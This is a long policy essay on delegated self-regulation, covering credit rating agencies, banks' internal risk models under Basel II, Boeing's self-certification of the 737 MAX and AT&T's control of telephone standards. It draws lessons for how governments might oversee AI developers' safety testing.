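FERC could have ordered NERC to submit a cold-weather standard at any time after the 2011 outages, but it didn't, so its inability to write standards itself doesn't explain the decade of delay before 2021. NERC's members might have resisted, but the 2010 dispute had already established that NERC would have to respond to such an order.

FERC's lack of power to write the standard itself mattered more after February 2023, by which time it had identified the loophole and wanted it closed. The third version took another two years and seven months to come into force. FERC would have needed perhaps a year to consult the industry and write its own text, and companies might then have challenged it in court. The members' veto therefore probably delayed the fix by one to two years, including at least one winter. NERC's board could have shortened the delay by using its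 special rule after the first failed ballot instead of the fourth.

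## Credit rating agencies and large banks as official judges of risk

FERC could at least send a weak reliability standard back to NERC, but American regulators kept no comparable power over credit ratings when they began using them in their rules. They chose a few private companies and used those companies' ratings to determine what banks, brokers and funds could hold. About thirty years later, an international agreement let the largest banks estimate the risks that determined how much capital they needed. Both arrangements relied on leading firms instead of an industry body, though supervisors had to approve the banks' methods.

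### How private opinions became law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The highest rating is AAA. Ratings of BBB− and above are called "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". In 1936 American regulators barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade.

The SEC went further in 1975. It required brokers to hold enough capital to survive a fall in the value of their investments, and to discount junk bonds more heavily than investment-grade ones when calculating their capital. The ratings had to come from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and SEC staff decided that Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch qualified (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

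Other rules came to depend on ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade securities, and that insurers' capital requirements varied with the ratings of their assets. A downgrade could therefore force investors to sell a bond, whatever they thought of it.

The SEC never defined the term or explained how an agency could earn recognition. An agency had to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The staff looked mainly at whether the market already treated the agency as credible, and that credibility was difficult for a newcomer to earn when its ratings had no legal use. The SEC proposed a definition in 1997 but acknowledged in June 2003 that it had never acted on the proposal. Staff had recognised nine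 agencies by 2005, and mergers had reduced them to five, according to the SEC (2005).

This is entrenchment, though it seems to have come more from an official shortcut than from lobbying by the agencies. Some heavy users of ratings were content with the arrangement. The Bond Market Association, which represented bond dealers, told the SEC in July 2003 that oversight of the agencies "functions reasonably well". Less than two years earlier, the three main agencies had rated Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt.

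### Paying for the grade

Investors originally bought ratings by subscription. In the 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Anyone could then see ratings for free, but the issuer paying for a rating wanted a high grade. This conflict of interest was tolerable for ordinary company bonds, because an agency had thousands of corporate customers and could risk annoying one of them.

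Mortgage securities made the conflict much worse. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on them in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost nothing until every layer below it was wiped out. Investors accepted lower interest on a layer rated AAA, so the bank wanted that layer to be as large as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a pool worth $1 billion. One agency will rate the top layer AAA only if the lower layers can absorb losses of 20 per cent, while another requires 15 per cent. By hiring the second agency, the bank can sell $850 million of AAA securities instead of $800 million. If AAA investors accept interest two percentage points lower than investors in the lower layers do, the bank saves $1 million a year on the extra $50 million.

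Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the ones they hired. A few investment banks brought most of the deals, so an agency that was strict with one of them risked losing dozens of deals. In a 2004 email published by a Senate inquiry, an S&P employee complained that S&P had lost a big mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P wanted a much larger cushion against losses. By early 2007, ratings of mortgage securities and similar products brought in 53 per cent of Moody's revenue, according to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

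The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six American companies had that grade in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, and 73 per cent fell to junk.

Some of this was honest error. The agencies' models drew on data from years in which house prices had hardly ever fallen nationwide, and many people with no ratings to sell made the same mistake. But an agency that expects to lose business by being strict has little reason to look for flaws in a lenient model. Raymond McDaniel, then Moody's chief executive, told his board in October 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", a remark quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating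 Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. He pointed out that investors who already own a bond don't want a downgrade either.

Investors and taxpayers bore most of the loss. The agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that their ratings were opinions, protected as free speech under the Constitution. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017, to settle claims by the federal government and states.

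### What happened when Fitch grew

Many politicians and investors thought more competition was the answer. Becker and Milbourn tested this on company bonds, using Fitch's growth into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P and Moody's changed their ratings more where Fitch's share grew more.

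The older agencies' ratings became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn allowed for differences between individual firms, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and had weaker statistical support. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

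The most worrying result was that ratings predicted default less well where Fitch's share was high. In one version of the analysis, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Firms' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had expanded as elsewhere, which suggests that it had not simply expanded where defaults were hard to predict.

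One explanation is that an agency with a secure share of a profitable market would lose large future profits if its reputation suffered. Competition reduces those profits, and so weakens the agency's incentive to be accurate.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. In government debt, the effect of competition seems to depend on which agency gains share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

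There is little reason to expect competition to improve ratings while issuers choose and pay the rater, though it doesn't always make them worse. The same concern applies to competing AI verification organisations if developers can choose among them.

### Two reforms

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the informal letters with a registration process and let the SEC inspect the agencies, but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* dates Fitch's registration to 24 September 2007, by which time the market for mortgage securities was already collapsing.

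The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules and required the SEC to inspect every rating agency each year. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign raters to mortgage securities and similar products. This would have addressed the conflict of interest by stopping issuers from choosing their rater. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but never adopted such a system.

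The inspections do find problems. According to the SEC (2025), a sales employee at one small agency talked to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings, and the agency then hurriedly called an unscheduled rating meeting. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings but sent the employee a warning letter. A medium-sized agency failed to apply all its methods to one borrower for about five years, although several of its committees looked at that rating. The SEC doesn't name the agencies in these reports, so investors can't tell whose ratings to distrust.

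The reforms changed the market less than their supporters hoped. The three largest agencies had issued 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023. They took 91.9 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2023. But their overall share of ratings understates competition in other categories, because about three quarters of all ratings are of government securities, where newcomers have made hardly any progress.

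| Agency | All ratings, end of 2023 | Excluding government securities | Asset-backed securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Seven smaller agencies | 5.8% | 21.4% | 32.8% |

Asset-backed securities are claims on pools of loans, the business that went wrong before 2008. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, ranked first in rating mortgage securities for 2025 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*). By the second quarter of 2026, Fitch was ahead (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*).

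Ratings still carry legal weight in insurance, which the states regulate. Insurers increasingly use private ratings, which the public can't see. These made up 42 per cent of the securities filings that the state regulators' association reviewed in 2024, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 per cent of them. The regulators' association found that private ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average than those its own analysts gave. Kroll, a rating agency, called the research statistically unsound. Whether or not the ratings are inflated, the seller chooses the agency and the public can't see the result, which recreates much of the old problem.

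The SEC now gives reasons when it doubts an applicant. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones, a small agency, had enough money and managers to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, and promised a hearing. The process still restricts entry, but an applicant can answer the SEC's objections, which was hardly possible under the 1975 system.

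### Banks that calculate their own capital

Bank capital is money from shareholders that a bank doesn't have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually prefer to fund their lending with debt, which is cheaper. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital (1988), required €8 million of capital for an ordinary company loan of €100 million, however risky the company was. Banks responded by making riskier loans, which paid more interest and needed no extra capital.

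Basel II, agreed in 2004, tried to fix this. A bank could use a standard approach much like the old one, or use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year. A formula turns that probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the loan multiplied by the risk weight. The table applies the formula to a €100 million company loan with no collateral, a maturity of two and a half years and an assumed loss of 45 per cent if the borrower defaults.

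| Bank's estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |

If the bank lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1 to 0.5 per cent, it needs a quarter less capital, so the same capital can support about a third more lending, even though the borrower is no safer. At such low probabilities, it would take many loans and several years to show that the estimate was wrong.

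Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, to get the model approved and to check it every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them, and the people who understood the models best worked for the banks.

### Evidence from Germany and the United States

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to see how the models performed. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted the new approach, but they made about half the loans. They moved their loans over in stages as supervisors approved each model, so for a few years one bank's estimate for a company might determine how much capital that bank had to hold, while another bank's estimate for the same company did not affect its capital.

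For the same firm in the same year, banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimate determined their capital requirement. The lower estimates cut that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates the banks charged, which suggests that they knew the loans were no safer. Across all the loans under the new approach, Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

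The same banks' estimates for loans still outside the new system didn't have this bias, even though the study covers a recession, when a model built in good faith might also predict too few defaults. The bias was worse at banks that were short of capital, and where the rules gave banks more discretion.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate hardly changed, which suggests that banks did not go back and lower old estimates. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A loan officer can lower an estimate without falsifying anything, for example by leaving out a vague worry about a company's managers.

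The rules also favoured the largest banks, because only they could afford the approval process. Their lending grew by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. Smaller banks lost business to competitors whose advantage came partly from a lower capital requirement.

American data show a similar pattern. Large loans to companies often come from a group of banks, each of which makes its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 14,870 loans reported by 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, especially for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know little. The average default probabilities reported by a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could differ by a percentage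 point, enough to change the risk weight on a typical loan by about a third. The rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly.

Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine their capital, so they may have had less motive for bias than they did later. Another study, from the Federal Reserve Board, found that nine banks' default estimates differed substantially but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Honest disagreement about a company doesn't easily explain why the optimistic estimates came from the banks most in need of capital relief.

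### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that writes these agreements, added an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The committee later delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic.

The European Union set the floor at 50 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026, and it will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Some mortgages and unrated companies get easier treatment until the end of 2032. Britain has scheduled its version to start in January 2027. In the United States, Dodd-Frank already stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement.

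If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the last row of the table, the bank's own model would require €4.0 million of capital for each €100 million lent. Without the EU's exceptions, the floor would raise that to €4.4 million in 2026 and €5.8 million in 2030.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, and nobody has to prove the model wrong for it to apply. It doesn't correct optimism that leaves the bank's capital requirement above the floor, and it can make a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than their risk justifies. In many countries the standard approach uses credit ratings for companies that have them, so the check on the banks' judgement depends partly on the judgement of the rating agencies.

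### Banks and AI developers

An AI developer with a safety framework is like a bank that uses its own risk model. It decides how to test for dangerous capabilities, and a worrying result may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The German evidence suggests that the developer's judgement could become too lenient without anyone lying. Staff might choose tests that are hard to fail, or stop testing once an AI model has passed. Plosser and Santos's results suggest that the pressure to be lenient would be greatest at a developer that was short of money or falling behind its competitors.

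In some ways, an AI developer has more freedom than a bank. A bank estimates its risk, but the Basel formula sets how much capital it must hold based on that estimate. A developer with a voluntary framework also chooses the risk threshold and how to respond when it is reached, and can revise both. Supervisors must approve a bank's risk model before the bank can use it to calculate capital, and the default record of thousands of loans eventually exposes a bad model. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be tested against outcomes in the same way, because nobody can wait for that many catastrophes.

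AI developers' risk assessments are also harder to compare than banks', because several banks estimate the risk of the same borrower, while each developer mostly assesses its own models. An outside evaluator could run the same tests on all the developers' models. Developers publish some test results, though, whereas researchers could study the banks' estimates only because central banks gave them access to confidential records.

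A government could adapt the output floor to AI by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a given size, whatever the developer's own tests found. It would have to set that minimum with much less evidence than the Basel Committee, which had decades of data on loan losses.

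## Boeing: a manufacturer trusted to certify its own aircraft

In American aviation, a manufacturer's employees can give some of the approvals its aircraft need on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas a bank that uses its own risk model still needs a supervisor to approve it. Boeing had about 1,500 employees with this authority when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

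### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA issues a type certificate for a new airliner's design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. Proving that a design meets the rules takes so many tests and calculations that the FAA doesn't have the staff to check them all. For more than 50 years it has delegated much of the checking to qualified people in the industry, as regulators in other countries do.

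The 737 MAX is the best-documented case of this delegation, mainly because of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report cites the Transportation Department's inspector general, who reported that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

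The FAA used to appoint each approving engineer individually. Many worked for manufacturers, but they dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an experienced company choose and manage its own approving staff. These employees now dealt with the FAA's engineers through company managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that the new system lacked this check.

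The FAA kept the power to issue the type certificate. It also intended to review safety-critical and novel features itself, and to delegate only what was low-risk or well understood. But the FAA decides which features belong in each group, and it can delegate more as a project goes on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

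### A champion firm that nobody appointed

Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. It is a national champion in practice, though no law gave it that position. The government relies on it for exports and military aircraft, and the FAA accepts its judgement on many technical questions. The FAA regulates many other manufacturers, including makers of engines and business jets, but none could replace Boeing. Airlines can buy from Airbus, Boeing's European rival, though they may wait years for delivery.

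The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 42 staff, or about one for every 36 Boeing employees with approval authority. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX for the FAA counted 24 engineers in the office, only six of them senior. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the larger 787.

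In an FAA staff survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff the survey covered replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's poor oversight. The examples of managers siding with Boeing support that explanation, but a shortage of engineers would have weakened oversight even at an independent agency.

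### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new engines' size and position tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

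Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the discounts could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed.

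Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. During test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 its managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

The first version of MCAS had needed a second signal, an unusually high g-force, before it would act. The new one could act on a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate repeatedly. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

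### A hazard rated too low

Manufacturers rate how dangerous each possible failure would be. A "major" failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in ten million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed the system to rely on one sensor.

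That rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not change its assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, later found that Boeing's simulator tests had also omitted the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

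After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. As with the German banks' estimates of default, the people judging the risk worked for a company that gained from a low estimate.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing has denied hiding MCAS, and it did tell the FAA about the system by name and describe it as new. But after redesigning MCAS in 2016, Boeing didn't update its certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company about the change. Hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The group agreed, unaware that MCAS had become more powerful. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

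Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in the flight tests, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices. The people who most needed to know learned of the change only after the first crash.

Boeing's approving staff knew about several of the problems too.

| Date | What approving staff knew or asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to play down MCAS as a new function | One of them agreed to the plan |
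| 2015 | One asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 2015–2018 | At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result | None told the FAA |
| 2016 | One worried about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Colleagues dismissed the concerns, though Boeing made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | One knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAXs | This employee agreed to delay the repair until 2020 |

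Most of this silence broke no rule, because approving staff had no general duty to report their concerns to the FAA. They also had reasons to keep quiet, since Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. False readings from a newly fitted sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit had told the crew how to regain control by cutting power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning.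 Poor maintenance and record-keeping contributed to the crash, but Boeing should have expected a sensor to fail sometimes.

In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA could have grounded the plane then, but it decided that a warning to pilots was enough while Boeing worked on the software.

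Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA let the plane fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate.

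In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About $1.8 billion of this was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The grounding cost Boeing at least $20 billion. Avoiding that cost should have been a powerful reason to build MCAS properly, but the managers trying to stay on schedule evidently didn't expect such a loss.

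### Did delegation fail, or oversight?

The best argument for delegation is how safe flying became while the FAA relied on it. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years to 2018, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Flying can clearly be very safe under delegation, but delegation may not have caused the improvement, since pilot training, engines and collision warnings also got better. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because they cover only American airlines and the crashes happened abroad.

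The FAA would find it difficult to take back all the certification work it has delegated. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. If that is a yearly cost, it comes to about $2.20 for each of the 811 million passengers on domestic flights that year, which they could probably afford. Hiring would be harder than raising the money, because many of the people who understand a new Boeing aircraft well enough to approve it already work for Boeing.

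The MAX case offers some support for using the manufacturer's experts. Before the FAA approved the design, Boeing's approving staff asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation, both of which were central to the crashes. An FAA engineer who knew the aircraft less well might never have asked. But colleagues who wanted to finish the aircraft could dismiss the questions without the FAA hearing about them. The 2005 system made that more likely by putting company managers between the approving staff and the FAA.

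Other mistakes were failures of FAA oversight. The agency initially kept responsibility for reviewing MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. It also failed to share what its test pilots knew and let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. Ending delegation would have prevented only the first of these mistakes.

The FAA also approved the MAX as an update of the 1967 design and accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive. An official committee concluded in January 2020 that treating the MAX as a new design wouldn't have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this "utterly incorrect". The engineer was probably right, at least about the warnings, because a new design would have needed to meet the modern standard, and the pilots in both crashes faced a confusing mixture of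 alarms.

### The 2020 law

Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve a large manufacturer's choice of approving engineers and to give those engineers advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly. It also bans company managers from interfering with the engineers' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a critical flight control without a pilot's command, a clear response to MCAS. Before the FAA delegates decisions about critical features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

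These are sensible changes, but Boeing still pays the staff who approve its aircraft. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made these staff more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not approve airliners without modern cockpit warnings. Boeing hadn't finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and its chief executive said it might cancel the largest, the MAX 10, if the deadline stayed. Congress removed the deadline in December 2022. In return, it required Boeing to add other safety features across the MAX fleet, including a better way to detect false angle-of-attack readings.

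The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) describes as extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing (2026) says the new model includes the improved angle-of-attack system. Approval also began a three-year period for airlines to update the MAXs they already fly, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The compromise will therefore make older aircraft safer, but Congress agreed to it after the country's only large airliner manufacturer threatened to drop a product.

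### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. Boeing's factory workers had removed the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby. They put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place, and nobody recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

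Delegated certification can't explain why the Alaska aircraft left the factory in 2023 with bolts missing. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAXs in 2019, so its own inspectors were making the final checks at the time. They would have had to take the cabin wall apart to discover the problem. Having the government give final approval instead of the company does little good if the fault is already hidden by then.

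In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee, trying to meet a delivery schedule, had pressed one of the approving staff to sign off a MAX which the staff member had judged didn't meet the standards. If so, the ban on interference hadn't ended the pressure, although this time the FAA found out.

### Powers taken back and returned

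The FAA has moved control over finished aircraft back and forth since the second crash.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAXs |
| 2022 | FAA takes over certificates for new 787s because of production faults |
| January 2024 | FAA limits 737 MAX production to 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternate weeks |
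| July 2026 | Boeing regains the certificates for both models; the MAX limit has risen to 47 a month |

*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026, Associated Press) reported that Boeing's staff and government inspectors had reached similar findings when they checked aircraft in alternate weeks. That was a good way to test whether Boeing was ready, and few of the industries that delegate checking have tried anything like it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the results are weaker evidence of how carefully its staff will check aircraft in a few years. The FAA also spent eight months reviewing Boeing's production and quality systems (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

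The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The door plug case supports his argument, since an inspector watching the repair would have been much more likely to notice the missing bolts than one inspecting the finished cabin. The benefit depends on the FAA moving its inspectors to that work instead of cutting their numbers.

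The FAA still has some control over Boeing's expansion. In November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). The Transportation Department's inspector general has also opened a review of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, published by the German trade site airliners.de.

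The certificates that Boeing regained in July cover individual aircraft. The problems with MCAS arose in design approval, where Boeing's staff kept many of their powers throughout. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in 2022, although Boeing had asked for five, and renewed it for another three in 2025.

### When the regulator can't do without the firm

The FAA relies on Boeing for much of what it knows about Boeing's aircraft. Foreign regulators provided some independent scrutiny, and they made it harder for the FAA to wait by grounding the MAX first. They had less reason than the American government to protect Boeing, and they could keep its aircraft out of their own airspace.

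Punishing Boeing is also difficult. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 investigations into Boeing's manufacturing and compliance for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company failed to improve. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. The FAA collected another $5.4 million in 2021, after Boeing had missed some of its targets. Fines this small are clearly weak enforcement. Yet closing Boeing's factories or withdrawing its authorisation altogether would hurt airlines, suppliers and workers who had done nothing wrong.

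The production limit was a better penalty. It stopped Boeing from earning more by building faster, let airlines keep the aircraft they already had, and allowed the FAA to offer a higher limit in return for improvement. It also addressed part of the problem, because rushed workers make more mistakes.

An aviation-style regulator for AI would probably face some of the same difficulties, though a government with several frontier developers would depend less on any one of them. The regulator would need its own experts, and the developers' safety staff would need a way to reach them without going through a manager. It would also need penalties it was willing to use, such as delaying a developer's next model while leaving the current one available to customers.

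## AT and T and China's chosen AI companies: standards in the hands of state-backed firms

AT&T wrote its own technical rules, whereas Boeing's staff checked aircraft against rules that the FAA had written. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984 and for decades decided what anyone could connect to its lines. The government tolerated its monopoly, regulated its prices and usually accepted its engineers' judgement. China has named several firms as AI champions since 2017. They also help write technical standards, but the Chinese government is much more willing to overrule them.

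### One company responsible for the whole network

In 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust dispute partly by letting independent telephone companies that didn't compete with it use its long-distance lines, and it kept its dominant position. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes the Bell System, the group of companies AT&T controlled. Western Electric made the telephones, Bell Laboratories did the research, and 24 operating companies provided local service. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated AT&T's interstate business. AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance and business calls and used the profit to keep home and rural service cheap. This gave regulators a reason unrelated to engineering to protect the monopoly.

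AT&T's customers rented their telephones from the company. Its tariff, the terms a telephone company files with its regulator, barred them from attaching any device it hadn't supplied, "whether physically, by induction or otherwise". Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, traces the ban to private contracts of 1899. AT&T looked for breaches and could cut off a customer who refused to remove a device.

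AT&T had a serious argument for the ban. Telephone lines connect everyone's equipment, so a badly made device in one house could put a dangerous voltage on a wire that a repair worker is holding, or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. AT&T argued that it couldn't take responsibility for the network unless it controlled every part. It also feared that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

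The network's record supported this argument. Bell engineers designed the electronic exchanges they introduced in 1965 to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. By 1980 about 93 per cent of American households had a telephone. But good engineers and a steady income, rather than the ban on other companies' equipment, could explain much of this record.

### The cup on the mouthpiece

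The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. About 40,000 were in use in 1950, roughly one for every 900 Bell telephones. AT&T told customers to remove them, and some distributors stopped selling them. Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC in December 1948. Tran shows that the popular version of the story, in which AT&T sued the small manufacturer, is wrong.

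The FCC took seven years to decide, and the ban stayed in force throughout. In December 1955 it ruled for AT&T. It accepted that the cup did not physically damage the network, but found that the cup made the speaker slightly harder to understand and counted this as a harm to the public.

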